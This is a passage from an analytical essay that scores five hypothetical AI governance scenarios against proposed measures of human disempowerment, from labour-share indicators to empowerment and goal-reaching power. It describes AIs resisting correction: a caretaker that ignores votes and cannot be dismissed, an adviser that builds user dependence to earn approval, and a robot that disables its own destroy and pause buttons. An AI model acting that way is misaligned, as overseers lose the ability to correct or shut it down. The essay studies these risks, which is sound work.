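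A measure based on the definition would have to avoid two mistakes. One is to measure control by how many of people's wants come true. That would bring welfare back into the measure, because the caretaker satisfies most wants, and only the condition about foregone conclusions excludes them.

The other mistake is to let people name their own goals. Chin and colleagues count you as in control if you set only plausible goals and have the means to attain them. The caretaker's subjects might stop wanting cars once they knew they could never have them, and want only things it permits, such as a day at the beach. The trip would depend on their own effort, and they would get there every time. Taken literally, the general definition would then put them in control. The version for humanity is stricter, because a day at the beach does not determine anyone's future but their own. A measure based on it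 should use the same list of goals in all five societies, including some that the AI opposes.

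## How do indicators of who acts and decides score a steward?

To find out whether its people were losing influence, a government would probably start with figures it could collect, such as the share of the country's work that people still do. Kulveit and colleagues propose a set of such figures, but acknowledge that many of the systems they want to track have no outside reference point for checking a measure. The five cases can serve as that reference point.

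### Who does the work

The proposed indicators cover three areas:

- Economic indicators include labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people.
- Cultural indicators include the proportion of widely consumed content that people rather than AI mainly created, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become. Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of how well AI systems can sway emotions, write persuasively and create new ideologies.
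- Political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, the part AI plays in legal processes, policymaking and security, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

Most of these indicators record who does something. The table gives illustrative scores from 0 to 1 for four of them and for election turnout. A higher score is supposed to mean that people are more involved in what happens.

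| Indicator | Self-government | Revocable delegation | Obedient steward | Caretaker | Harmful ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of popular content that people made | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of major corporate decisions that people make | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| How easily people can understand the laws | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
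| Turnout at elections | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

All five indicators fail the test. The score for corporate decisions drops by 0.7 when people take on an AI they can dismiss, and by only another 0.1 when they lose the power to dismiss it. To pass, the second drop would have to be more than twice the first. A minister relying on this score would be alarmed by the harmless change and hardly notice the loss of the power to dismiss the AI.

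The clarity of the laws is an even worse indicator, because it gives the caretaker the highest score. The caretaker could write very clear laws, such as a one-sentence ban on driving. A parliament under revocable delegation might pass long, messy compromises that few people read, even though their representatives had argued over every clause.

Turnout is not on Kulveit and colleagues' list, but a statistician might well use it to judge whether democracy still works. A caretaker that noticed how much people like working and voting could provide both. It could raise labour's share of GDP by paying everyone to make chairs and then storing the chairs in a warehouse. It could also hold elections for a parliament but carry out only the laws it agreed with. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen without anybody planning it. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly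 asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law was.

The only indicator on the list that directly concerns influence is how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, but it is hard to measure. Counting how often the outcome matches the vote is not enough. Suppose a society run by a caretaker and a poor, badly organised democracy each hold 100 referendums. The caretaker carries out 92 of the results because it would have done those things anyway, while the democracy carries out 75. The caretaker scores higher, and the total obscures the eight results it refused, which are the informative ones.

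"Unsupervised" spending has a similar problem. If supervising spending only means watching it, the caretaker's spending could be fully supervised, because the caretaker hides nothing. If supervision also requires the power to stop a payment, the indicator would distinguish the caretaker from revocable delegation.

Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. The human share of activity can still give a useful warning, because people whose work nobody needs have less to bargain with. Revocable delegation also assumes that people could manage without their AI, which would be hard to believe if they had done only a tenth of the work for forty years. A low human share of activity is therefore much better evidence about how long people will keep the power to remove an AI than about whether they have it now.

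### A company that measures its own automation

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released a working index of this kind in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The estimate uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

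By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on its internal records, including Slack messages.

The index measures who does the work. Anthropic's staff could presumably switch Claude off and carry on more slowly, which would make the company a small example of revocable delegation. If they could no longer switch it off but kept writing prompts and watching the results, the index could still be 26%.

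Level 5 comes closer to separating the cases. Mint describes it as the point where AI identifies a problem, works out what needs doing, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. The caretaker does this for a whole society. But the AI in revocable delegation might do it too, if people were happy to let it find and mend leaking pipes until somebody complained.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the extent of automation separately from people's ability to oversee it. Its metrics include how researchers divide their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert control. Incidents of subversion would be a valuable warning while people still had control, but under an established steward the count could be zero, because the steward refuses openly and has no overseers to get around.

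### Conversations with a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in individual conversations, using 1.5 million that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A smaller model filtered out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

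On their definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that fails to express her view. Transcripts rarely reveal what users truly value, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for such harm:

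- Reality distortion potential arises when the AI might distort a user's beliefs. In severe cases it confirmed delusions, for example that government agents were persecuting the user.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions or actions that express their values. Some asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

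Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe ratings each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

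In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had already acted on a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user regretted following the AI's advice. They think both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret something may never go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

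Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. These ratings do not show how the same users would have rated a different answer, but they are a reason to doubt that people's approval of an AI would reveal a loss they had not noticed.

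On this measure, all five cases could score equally well, because none of the AIs deceives people or changes what they want. The caretaker could tell a woman the truth, help her work out what she values and leave her to write her own love letters, but it would still refuse to bring back her car. The AI in revocable delegation would talk to her in the same way.

Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. They leave to future work the more structural forms of disempowerment, in which AI narrows what people are able to do. They also warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for a user's risks disempowering her, "however well-intentioned". This fairly describes how the caretaker governs, but their measure would detect it only in what the AI tells one person at a time.

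### How a considerate assistant behaves

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models directly instead of analysing their past conversations with users. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and measures six kinds of behaviour that should support it. One AI model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, in the voice of a user. Another scored the replies of 25 models, starting each reply at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

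| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above something like money | Helping on the user's terms | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | Pointing it out | 39.6% |
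| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | Leaving it to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Asking guiding questions and holding back the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining, and explaining the limits and dangers | 33.0% |

Scores varied widely. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. On social boundaries, one of its 2024 models scored 93.5% and a later one 12.7%, so newer models do not necessarily support agency better. People also disagree about what deserves a high score. When 468 crowdworkers marked a sample of the replies, the AI marker agreed moderately well with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual crowdworkers agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32). Sturgeon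 and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise.

An AI caretaker could earn full marks on the benchmark by asking what you meant before replanning your garden, respecting your love of palindromes, correcting your mistakes, teaching you calculus and declining a romantic relationship with you. Hinton's AI mother would score lower because she would accept a personal relationship, but her score would not depend on whether anyone could dismiss her. The benchmark could not test a self-governing society with no AI.

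Deferring important decisions is the behaviour closest to influence, but the tests concern personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job. A public version could have someone ask the AI that runs a town to decide whether the hospital should close. A caretaker might well hand that decision back to the residents, but it would be choosing to do so, and the test would not show whether the residents could have made the decision against its wishes.

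### Asking people how much say they have

Surveys can at least ask about public decisions. The American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, has asked since 1952 whether people like the respondent have any say in what the government does. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries how much choice and control they feel they have over their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. That question would miss most of what the caretaker's subjects have lost, because they still run their private lives.

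People might answer even the question about government wrongly. The caretaker listens to them and usually agrees, so most of what they ask for happens, and they may reasonably think it happens because they asked. People also tend to feel some control over things they merely take part in. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer described office workers who bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, although the odds were the same.

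Suppose a survey asks people to rate their say in public life from 0 to 10. Citizens who govern themselves often complain, and might answer 5. People in revocable delegation and people under the caretaker might both answer 8, and the harmful ruler's subjects might answer 1. The survey fails the test, and it ranks the caretaker above self-government.

A factual question would work better, such as whether the AI would step down if most people voted to dismiss it. People in the five cases should answer correctly, because nobody has deceived them about who governs. The survey would then pass, but only because people had already learned the answer in some other way. In revocable delegation, they know they can overrule the AI because they have done it. If nobody had ever tried, they would be guessing.

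### Wants that suit the steward

Surveys become even less reliable if the steward influences what people want. The sociologist Steven Lukes distinguished three faces of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The first is getting your way when people openly disagree, as the caretaker does over cars. The second is keeping a question off the agenda, as the caretaker would if parliament never got to debate dismissing it. The third is shaping what people want so that they never disagree with you.

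Suppose the caretaker's subjects want 100 things for their society and it grants 90 of them. If it then persuades people, through schools, films and friendly conversation, to stop wanting the other ten, its score on a measure of satisfied wishes rises from 90% to 100%, although it has done nothing new for them. The simulations by Mitelut and colleagues suggest that this need not be deliberate.

People can also shrink their own wants to fit what is available, usually without noticing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. A man born under the caretaker might find driving vulgar and sincerely say in a survey that he had no wish to overrule anybody.

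Critics of Lukes ask how anyone could know that a contented person's wants are not really hers. A researcher who claims to know people's real interests better than they do is behaving rather like the caretaker. Elster offered a partial answer. If you want something and were free to do otherwise, a lack of alternatives cannot be what made you want it. When people in revocable delegation keep an AI they could dismiss, that is fairly good evidence that they want it. The caretaker's subjects may say just as sincerely that they want theirs, but this is much weaker evidence because they cannot dismiss it. Elster's test does not rule out wants that the AI has deliberately instilled. If an AI taught people to love it, they might never use their power to dismiss it.

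### Records of overruling

A record of people overruling the AI, and of the change that followed, would distinguish revocable delegation from the caretaker in real data. Each entry would need to include what the AI advised, what people decided instead, whether the AI still objected when their decision took effect, and whether the change lasted. If people voted to bring back cars, for example, the entry would include whether the cars returned and whether they were still on the roads five years later. Cases where the AI changed its mind would not count, since the caretaker can change its mind too.

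The illustrative scores below show the share of such decisions that took effect. For self-government, where no AI is in charge, the scores cover decisions that went against the elected government's wishes.

| | Self-government | Revocable delegation | Obedient steward | Caretaker | Harmful ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to overrule whoever governs | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions to remove whoever governs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

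Both rows pass the test easily, but the obedient steward scores differently on each. A researcher who kept only one would be taking a side on whether a steward's obedience is enough to give humans influence.

The closest thing to such a record today may be the one Anthropic keeps of its own AI agents. Raj reports that about 30,000 of them were working at any given time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a human.

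These figures show that something can stop the agents. But the monitor usually takes seconds, so it must itself be automatic, and blocking an action is different from choosing another course and having it carried out. The rate of one block in 47,000 is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

An override record could be empty because people trust their AI and rarely overrule it, or because they have learned that it never gives way and have stopped trying. A steward could also give way on trivial matters to improve its record. Researchers could reduce this second problem by scoring large and small decisions separately.

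Trials would help with the first problem. A country could choose a region and a service, such as the water supply, by lottery, take the AI off that service for a month, and see whether people could run it. The trial would test both whether the AI hands over control and whether people can cope without it, which was Minsky's worry about the off switch. It would have to include some services the AI did not want to give up, because an AI might willingly hand over the water supply for a month but refuse to hand over other services. People could die if a hospital system failed, so a government might reasonably start with parks and libraries, though success there would not prove much about power stations.

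Somebody independent would have to keep the records, and the experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that this will be difficult. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster. A steward could give an equally public-spirited reason for withholding its records, and nobody could overrule its decision, just as nobody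 could overrule Anthropic's.

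## How do formal measures of human power score a steward?

Formal measures do not need a record of people overruling their AI, because they calculate what people could bring about, whether or not they ever try. They need a mathematical model of the society, which has three ingredients:

- A state describes the situation at one moment, in whatever detail the model needs. "The AI governs and the law bans cars" could be a state.
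- An action is something a person or an AI can do in a state, such as voting to bring back cars. The model gives the probability of each possible next state after each combination of actions.
- Value is how well things go for someone by her own goals. In each round she gets a number for her situation, say 1 if she can drive and 0 if she cannot. The value of a plan is the total or average of these numbers over the rounds to come if she follows it. Later rounds often count for slightly less than earlier ones.

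It is simplest to begin by treating the whole population as one person with one vote.

### Empowerment

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions determine later states, and ignores her goals. The idea comes from the theory of communication. The person's actions are like messages sent into the world, later states are what arrives, and empowerment is the most information that can get through:

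empowerment = max [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know her action A. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. "Max" means that the calculation uses the mix of actions that makes H(S) − H(S | A) largest, which may not be the mix she would choose. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, stresses that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, not what it does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero bits if her actions don't affect the later state and log₂ *N* bits if she can pick any of *N* distinguishable states.

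Suppose people can vote for or against bringing back cars.

If the result of their vote always takes effect, they have 1 bit. When they vote each way half the time, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss to an observer who doesn't know the vote, and certain to one who does.

Now suppose that a steward ignores the vote 90% of the time and keeps the ban. A vote against cars always leads to a ban, and a vote for cars leads to a ban nine times in ten. Communication engineers call this a Z-channel, because one message always gets through and the other usually turns into it. Its capacity is

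log₂(1 + 0.1 × 0.9⁹) = log₂(1.0387) ≈ 0.055 bits

By this measure, people who get their way one time in ten when they want cars have about a twentieth of the influence of people who always get their way.

If the steward instead copies every vote into law, they have 1 bit again. They would also have 1 bit if it always did the opposite, since their vote would still determine the outcome.

To score the five cases, suppose that society faces three contested questions: whether to bring back cars, whether to build a dam that the AI dislikes, and whether to replace whoever governs. It also faces twenty minor yes-or-no questions, such as whether to paint the park benches green, which the caretaker gladly leaves to a vote. If people's votes reliably take effect wherever they have a say, the scores in bits are as follows.

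| Questions counted | Self-government | Revocable delegation | Obedient steward | Caretaker | Harmful ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three contested ones | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All twenty-three | 23 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Empowerment passes the test on the contested questions but fails it on the full list. There, people lose only 3 bits when they move from revocable delegation to the caretaker, and 20 when they move from the caretaker to the harmful ruler. Both rows use the same formula and differ only in what counts as part of the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a standard way to make this choice, a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future an agent seeks to control, so whoever chooses the sensor decides whether benches count as much as dams.

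In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may give her control over arbitrarily many things that matter to none of her possible goals, even when it could have let her attain all of those goals. A caretaker could therefore keep raising its score by adding votes on trivial matters such as benches.

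### POWER

Goals come back into the calculation with POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021 in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They wanted to show that agents with very different goals would tend to seek similar positions, such as having money or staying switched on. Apart from some rescaling, the POWER of a state is the average, over many possible goals, of the best value that someone could achieve from there:

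POWER(state) = average over goals of (best achievable value from that state)

The result depends on which goals are averaged. Suppose each goal assigns one random number between 0 and 1 to "cars" and another to "no cars". Someone who can choose gets the higher number, which averages 2/3, while someone stuck with one outcome averages 1/2. Self-government, revocable delegation and the obedient steward therefore score 0.67, and the caretaker and the harmful ruler score 0.5. POWER passes the test because random goals are as likely to favour one imposed outcome as the other, so the caretaker's kindness doesn't affect the average.

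Real people's goals are not random, however, and nearly everybody wants health and safety. Suppose POWER is averaged over ten goals, each worth 1 if achieved and 0 if not. Nine concern health, comfort and safety, and the tenth is to drive. People in revocable delegation can achieve all ten and score 1. The caretaker's subjects score 0.9, because it provides the first nine whatever they do. The harmful ruler's subjects score 0, and a poor self-governing society might score 0.6. POWER now fails as a measure of disempowerment, because it ranks the caretaker's subjects well above the self-governing society.

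The mathematician Adam Oberman objects that POWER gives a high score to a person who receives a lot of reward whatever she does, even though she controls nothing. He also objects to having to choose a distribution of goals at all. The philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney had already criticised Turner's theorems on that ground.

### An adviser that people come to rely on

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) builds a measure that does not average over goals and applies it to an AI that can only give advice. People may gradually stop ignoring its advice, even though their freedom to ignore it makes such an AI seem safe. In his example, an assistant that gives driving directions is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and could not find the way alone.

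The reliance weight, ε, is the probability that the person does what the AI advises in a given round. Otherwise, she does what she would have done anyway. At ε = 0 the AI has no effect, and at ε = 1 the result is the same as if the AI were acting directly. A caretaker does much more than advise, but it fits the model as an AI with a high ε.

The weight changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

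Here η is how strongly the AI's latest message builds dependence, for example by flattering her, and δ is how quickly reliance fades when such messages stop. With η = 0.1 and no fading, ε rises from 0 to 0.10 after one message, 0.19 after two, and just over 0.9 after 22.

Oberman shows that an AI can have a reason to do this even if nobody gave it a wish for control. Suppose users reward it with approval after each answer, and that users who rely on it approve more readily. A message that builds dependence earns slightly less approval now, because it is slightly less useful, and more approval in every later round. It pays off if the AI gives enough weight to the future. Let γ be the weight of each round relative to the one before, *c* the approval that such a message costs, and α the extra approval that reliance brings. Building dependence pays when

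γ > *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

With α = 1, *c* = η = 0.1 and no fading, the threshold for γ is 0.5. An AI with γ = 0.45 only answers questions. One with γ = 0.55 builds dependence for two rounds and then stops, and one with γ = 0.99 keeps building it until ε is about 0.99.

Checking the AI at launch does not help, because ε may be zero then and rise later without any single message looking dangerous. A cap on ε that the conversation cannot change limits how much the person can lose from then on. Wiping the AI's influence at regular intervals removes its motive to build dependence, if the intervals are short enough. In one of Oberman's examples, with γ = 0.95 and a slower η of 0.01, the AI's best strategy never builds dependence in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Neither safeguard undoes changes the AI has already made to the world.

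### Guaranteed value and the benevolence credit

To measure what the person loses as ε rises, Oberman uses her guaranteed value, the best she can secure whatever the AI does:

guaranteed value = max over her plans of [ min over the AI's messages of (value) ]

She picks a plan for the rounds in which she acts for herself, and guaranteed value is then calculated as if the AI sends whatever messages are worst for her. Oberman points out that this makes it a numerical version of Pettit's non-domination. He proves that guaranteed value never rises as ε rises, whatever her goals, provided that the AI could also advise anything she might have done by herself.

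He then defines a disempowerment index. It starts from the value that the person could have achieved alone at the beginning and subtracts the value she can expect now, given how the AI actually behaves. The index splits into three parts:

index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

- Displacement is how much less she could achieve alone from the present state than from the original one. It is positive if the AI has steered the world somewhere worse for her.
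- Channel loss is the gap between what she could achieve alone now and her guaranteed value.
- The benevolence credit is the gap between what she actually gets and her guaranteed value.

Oberman's benevolent case shows how these combine. In each round a person chooses between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task, and the AI always advises it. With ε = 0.9, she still gets 1 in every round. If the AI turned against her, it could send her to the easy task nine times in ten, so her guaranteed value is 0.1. Oberman comments that "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". Displacement is 0, the channel loss is 0.9 and the credit is 0.9, which gives an index of 0.

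In this case the AI adds nothing to the person's life. A steward is supposed to make people better off, so consider an extension that is not in Oberman's paper. A person acting alone gets 0.6 a round. Following the steward takes her to a state worth 1 that she could not reach by herself, and the worst that the steward could do to her is worth 0. With ε = 0.9, her average over a long run is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

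and her guaranteed value is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

| Per round, at ε = 0.9 | Oberman's benevolent case | Extension with a helpful steward |
|---|---|---|
| What she could achieve alone | 1 | 0.6 |
| What she actually gets | 1 | 0.96 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Displacement | 0 | 0 |
| Channel loss | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Benevolence credit | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Index | 0 | −0.36 |

The extension fits Oberman's definitions. He requires values between 0 and 1 and allows advice to lead to outcomes that none of the person's own actions would reach. Displacement is zero if each round starts afresh, so that the steward's actions in earlier rounds don't limit the person in the current one.

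The index is therefore negative, which means a gain in power, for someone who can secure only a tenth of what she could before. Guaranteed value is subtracted in both the channel loss and the credit, so it cancels out when the index subtracts one from the other. This leaves the value she had alone at the start minus the value she gets now. The index thus measures her welfare by her original goals, compared with a fixed starting point. Oberman includes the credit deliberately, because he wants the index to count the help an AI really gives, and he treats guaranteed value as the person's power. Publishing only the index would leave out the information about her power.

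The index can be negative even when there is displacement. Suppose the steward has torn up the roads, so that people acting alone could now achieve only 0.4 a round. Displacement is then 0.2, the guaranteed value falls to 0.04, people actually get 0.94, and the index is −0.34.

In Oberman's model, ε is both how often people follow the AI and how often they could not do otherwise, because only the AI's messages change it, so a person cannot decide to rely on the AI less. Under revocable delegation, people follow their AI nearly all the time but could stop tomorrow, and one number cannot describe both facts. The five cases score as follows, using the values from the extension and ε = 0.9 wherever it applies.

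| | Self-government | Revocable delegation | Obedient steward | Caretaker | Harmful ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed value, if ε is how often people follow the AI | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Guaranteed value, if ε is the share of decisions they cannot take back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Index, if ε is how often people follow the AI (higher is worse) | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.54 |

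Guaranteed value passes the test only if ε excludes decisions that people could take back, in which case that measure groups the obedient steward with the caretaker. The index fails because it gives revocable delegation and the caretaker the same score.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by how many goals people could reach, and they intend for an AI to increase it. Their AI would try to keep many possible goals within reach without guessing which ones people have, whereas an AI that tries to give people what they want has to guess what that is.

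A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, such as all those in which cars are legal. For each goal *g*, the AI estimates *C*, the probability that the person would reach it if she pursued it, allowing for her mistakes, her limited knowledge and the behaviour of others. Her power in bits is

power = log₂ (sum over goals of *C*²)

If she is sure to reach whichever of *k* goals she picks, her power is log₂ *k*, the same as her empowerment. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes gives her log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives her log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because each outcome has a probability of at most one half.

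Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a small simulated grid in which a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The five cases reuse the three contested questions, and each of the eight possible combinations of answers counts as one goal. We assume that a self-governing society reaches whichever combination it chooses with probability 0.9, and that the AI-run societies are fully reliable.

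| | Self-government | Revocable delegation | Obedient steward | Caretaker | Harmful ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals within reach | 8, at 90% each | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Power in bits | 2.7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The measure passes the test comfortably. The caretaker's subjects score 0 bits because only one future is open to them, however pleasant it is. The obedient steward scores closer to revocable delegation because the calculation uses what the AI actually does, not the worst it could do.

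The 2025 paper treats the obedient steward differently, however. When it predicts how people will act, it assumes that they expect the worst from any AI that has not bound itself by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham made this assumption to encourage the AI to make commitments, and admit that it is not realistic. In their example a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons:

- If the robot has committed itself to a labelled button for each task, a competent person has close to 1 bit.
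- If it does one of the tasks without waiting for her, she has 0 bits.
- If it plans to respond to the buttons but has not told her which is which, she presses one at random. She gets each task with probability one half, so her power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit.

By definition, the obedient steward accepts no limits on its power, so it would not make a binding commitment. Under this assumption, its subjects could score below the caretaker's, outside the range the test allows, even though it does everything they ask. The main equations in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) no longer include the assumption. Instead, the AI receives a model of how people behave, which can include what they have learned from its past conduct. People who have watched the steward obey for years would then ask for what they want, and the scores in the table apply.

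The choice of goals also affects the scores. The eight combinations exclude one another, so any future satisfies exactly one of them. Heitzig and Potham suggest this arrangement in 2025, but the 2026 version requires only that every state satisfy at least one goal. Suppose the list instead contains sixteen ordinary wishes that can all come true together. Twelve concern health, income and safety, and the caretaker opposes the other four. People under revocable delegation can satisfy all sixteen and score 4 bits. The caretaker's subjects get twelve without doing anything, which gives them log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. A self-governing society that could achieve ten would score 3.3, and a harmful ruler's subjects might score 0.

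This version fails the test because the formula adds up the goals that people would reach, including those they would have reached anyway. Chin and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a goal not be a foregone conclusion. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do something similar for goals that overlap. Their measure compares how often people get what they pursue with how often they would get it by chance, and both figures can come from records of how people use a system. Under the caretaker, people who want health always get it, but so does everyone else, so getting it adds nothing to their score.

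Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also connect the two measures counted in bits, empowerment and goal-reaching power. If people can reach many goals reliably, their empowerment must be at least fairly high, but high empowerment does not imply that they can reach any goal. For example, if a machine's buttons are secretly swapped, pressing them has as much effect on the world as before, but people get the wrong thing every time. In simulations of randomly generated situations, the two measures picked the same best state only about as often as a coin toss would.

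### An AI that protects people's power by keeping its own

An AI that tried to increase Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power would behave well in some ways. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, make promises that people could rely on and avoid giving them too many options. But if it could disable its own off switches, it might make itself a steward.

Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. A person can achieve far more goals with the robot's help. Pressing "destroy" would permanently end that help, so in most of the situations they analyse the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. If the robot expects her to use the buttons often, or if she depends heavily on its help, it may disable the pause button too.

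In the 2025 paper's example, a person can effectively reach 100 goals with the robot's help. If the robot expects her to press each button with a probability of 1% in every round in which she can, it disables the destroy button, however many goals she could reach alone. If it expects her to press "destroy" only 0.1% of the time, it leaves that button working provided that she could reach about 92 goals without the robot, so the people who depend on it most are the least able to get rid of it.

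The robot counts the ability to destroy it as one of the person's powers. It gives up that power on her behalf to protect a larger number of other powers, which raises the score. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the robot does it only when doing so increases human power as they measure it. Someone who thinks that the ability to dismiss a ruler protects all other powers will disagree. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce dependence on the system by making it assume a small chance of turning into an AI that acts at random or even tries to minimise people's power. The robot would then have to consider what people could do if it stopped being helpful, which would bring in some of the caution of guaranteed value.

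### One person, a fixed baseline and fixed wants

All these scores treat the population as one person, but influence is spread among many people who want different things. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the standard formula for empowerment does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

If a million other people are each equally likely to vote either way in a referendum on cars, one voter's ballot decides the result about once in 1,250 times. Her empowerment over the result is about half a millionth of a bit, compared with zero under the caretaker, so by this measure having a vote is almost the same as having none.

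Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a stranger result. In a close election, cars return with probability one half whichever way she votes, so her power over the question is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. Under the caretaker, the ban is certain and she scores 0 bits. Because the formula favors reliable outcomes, a subject with no say scores higher than the voter.

Heitzig and Potham do combine individual scores into one for the population:

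population's power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−power))

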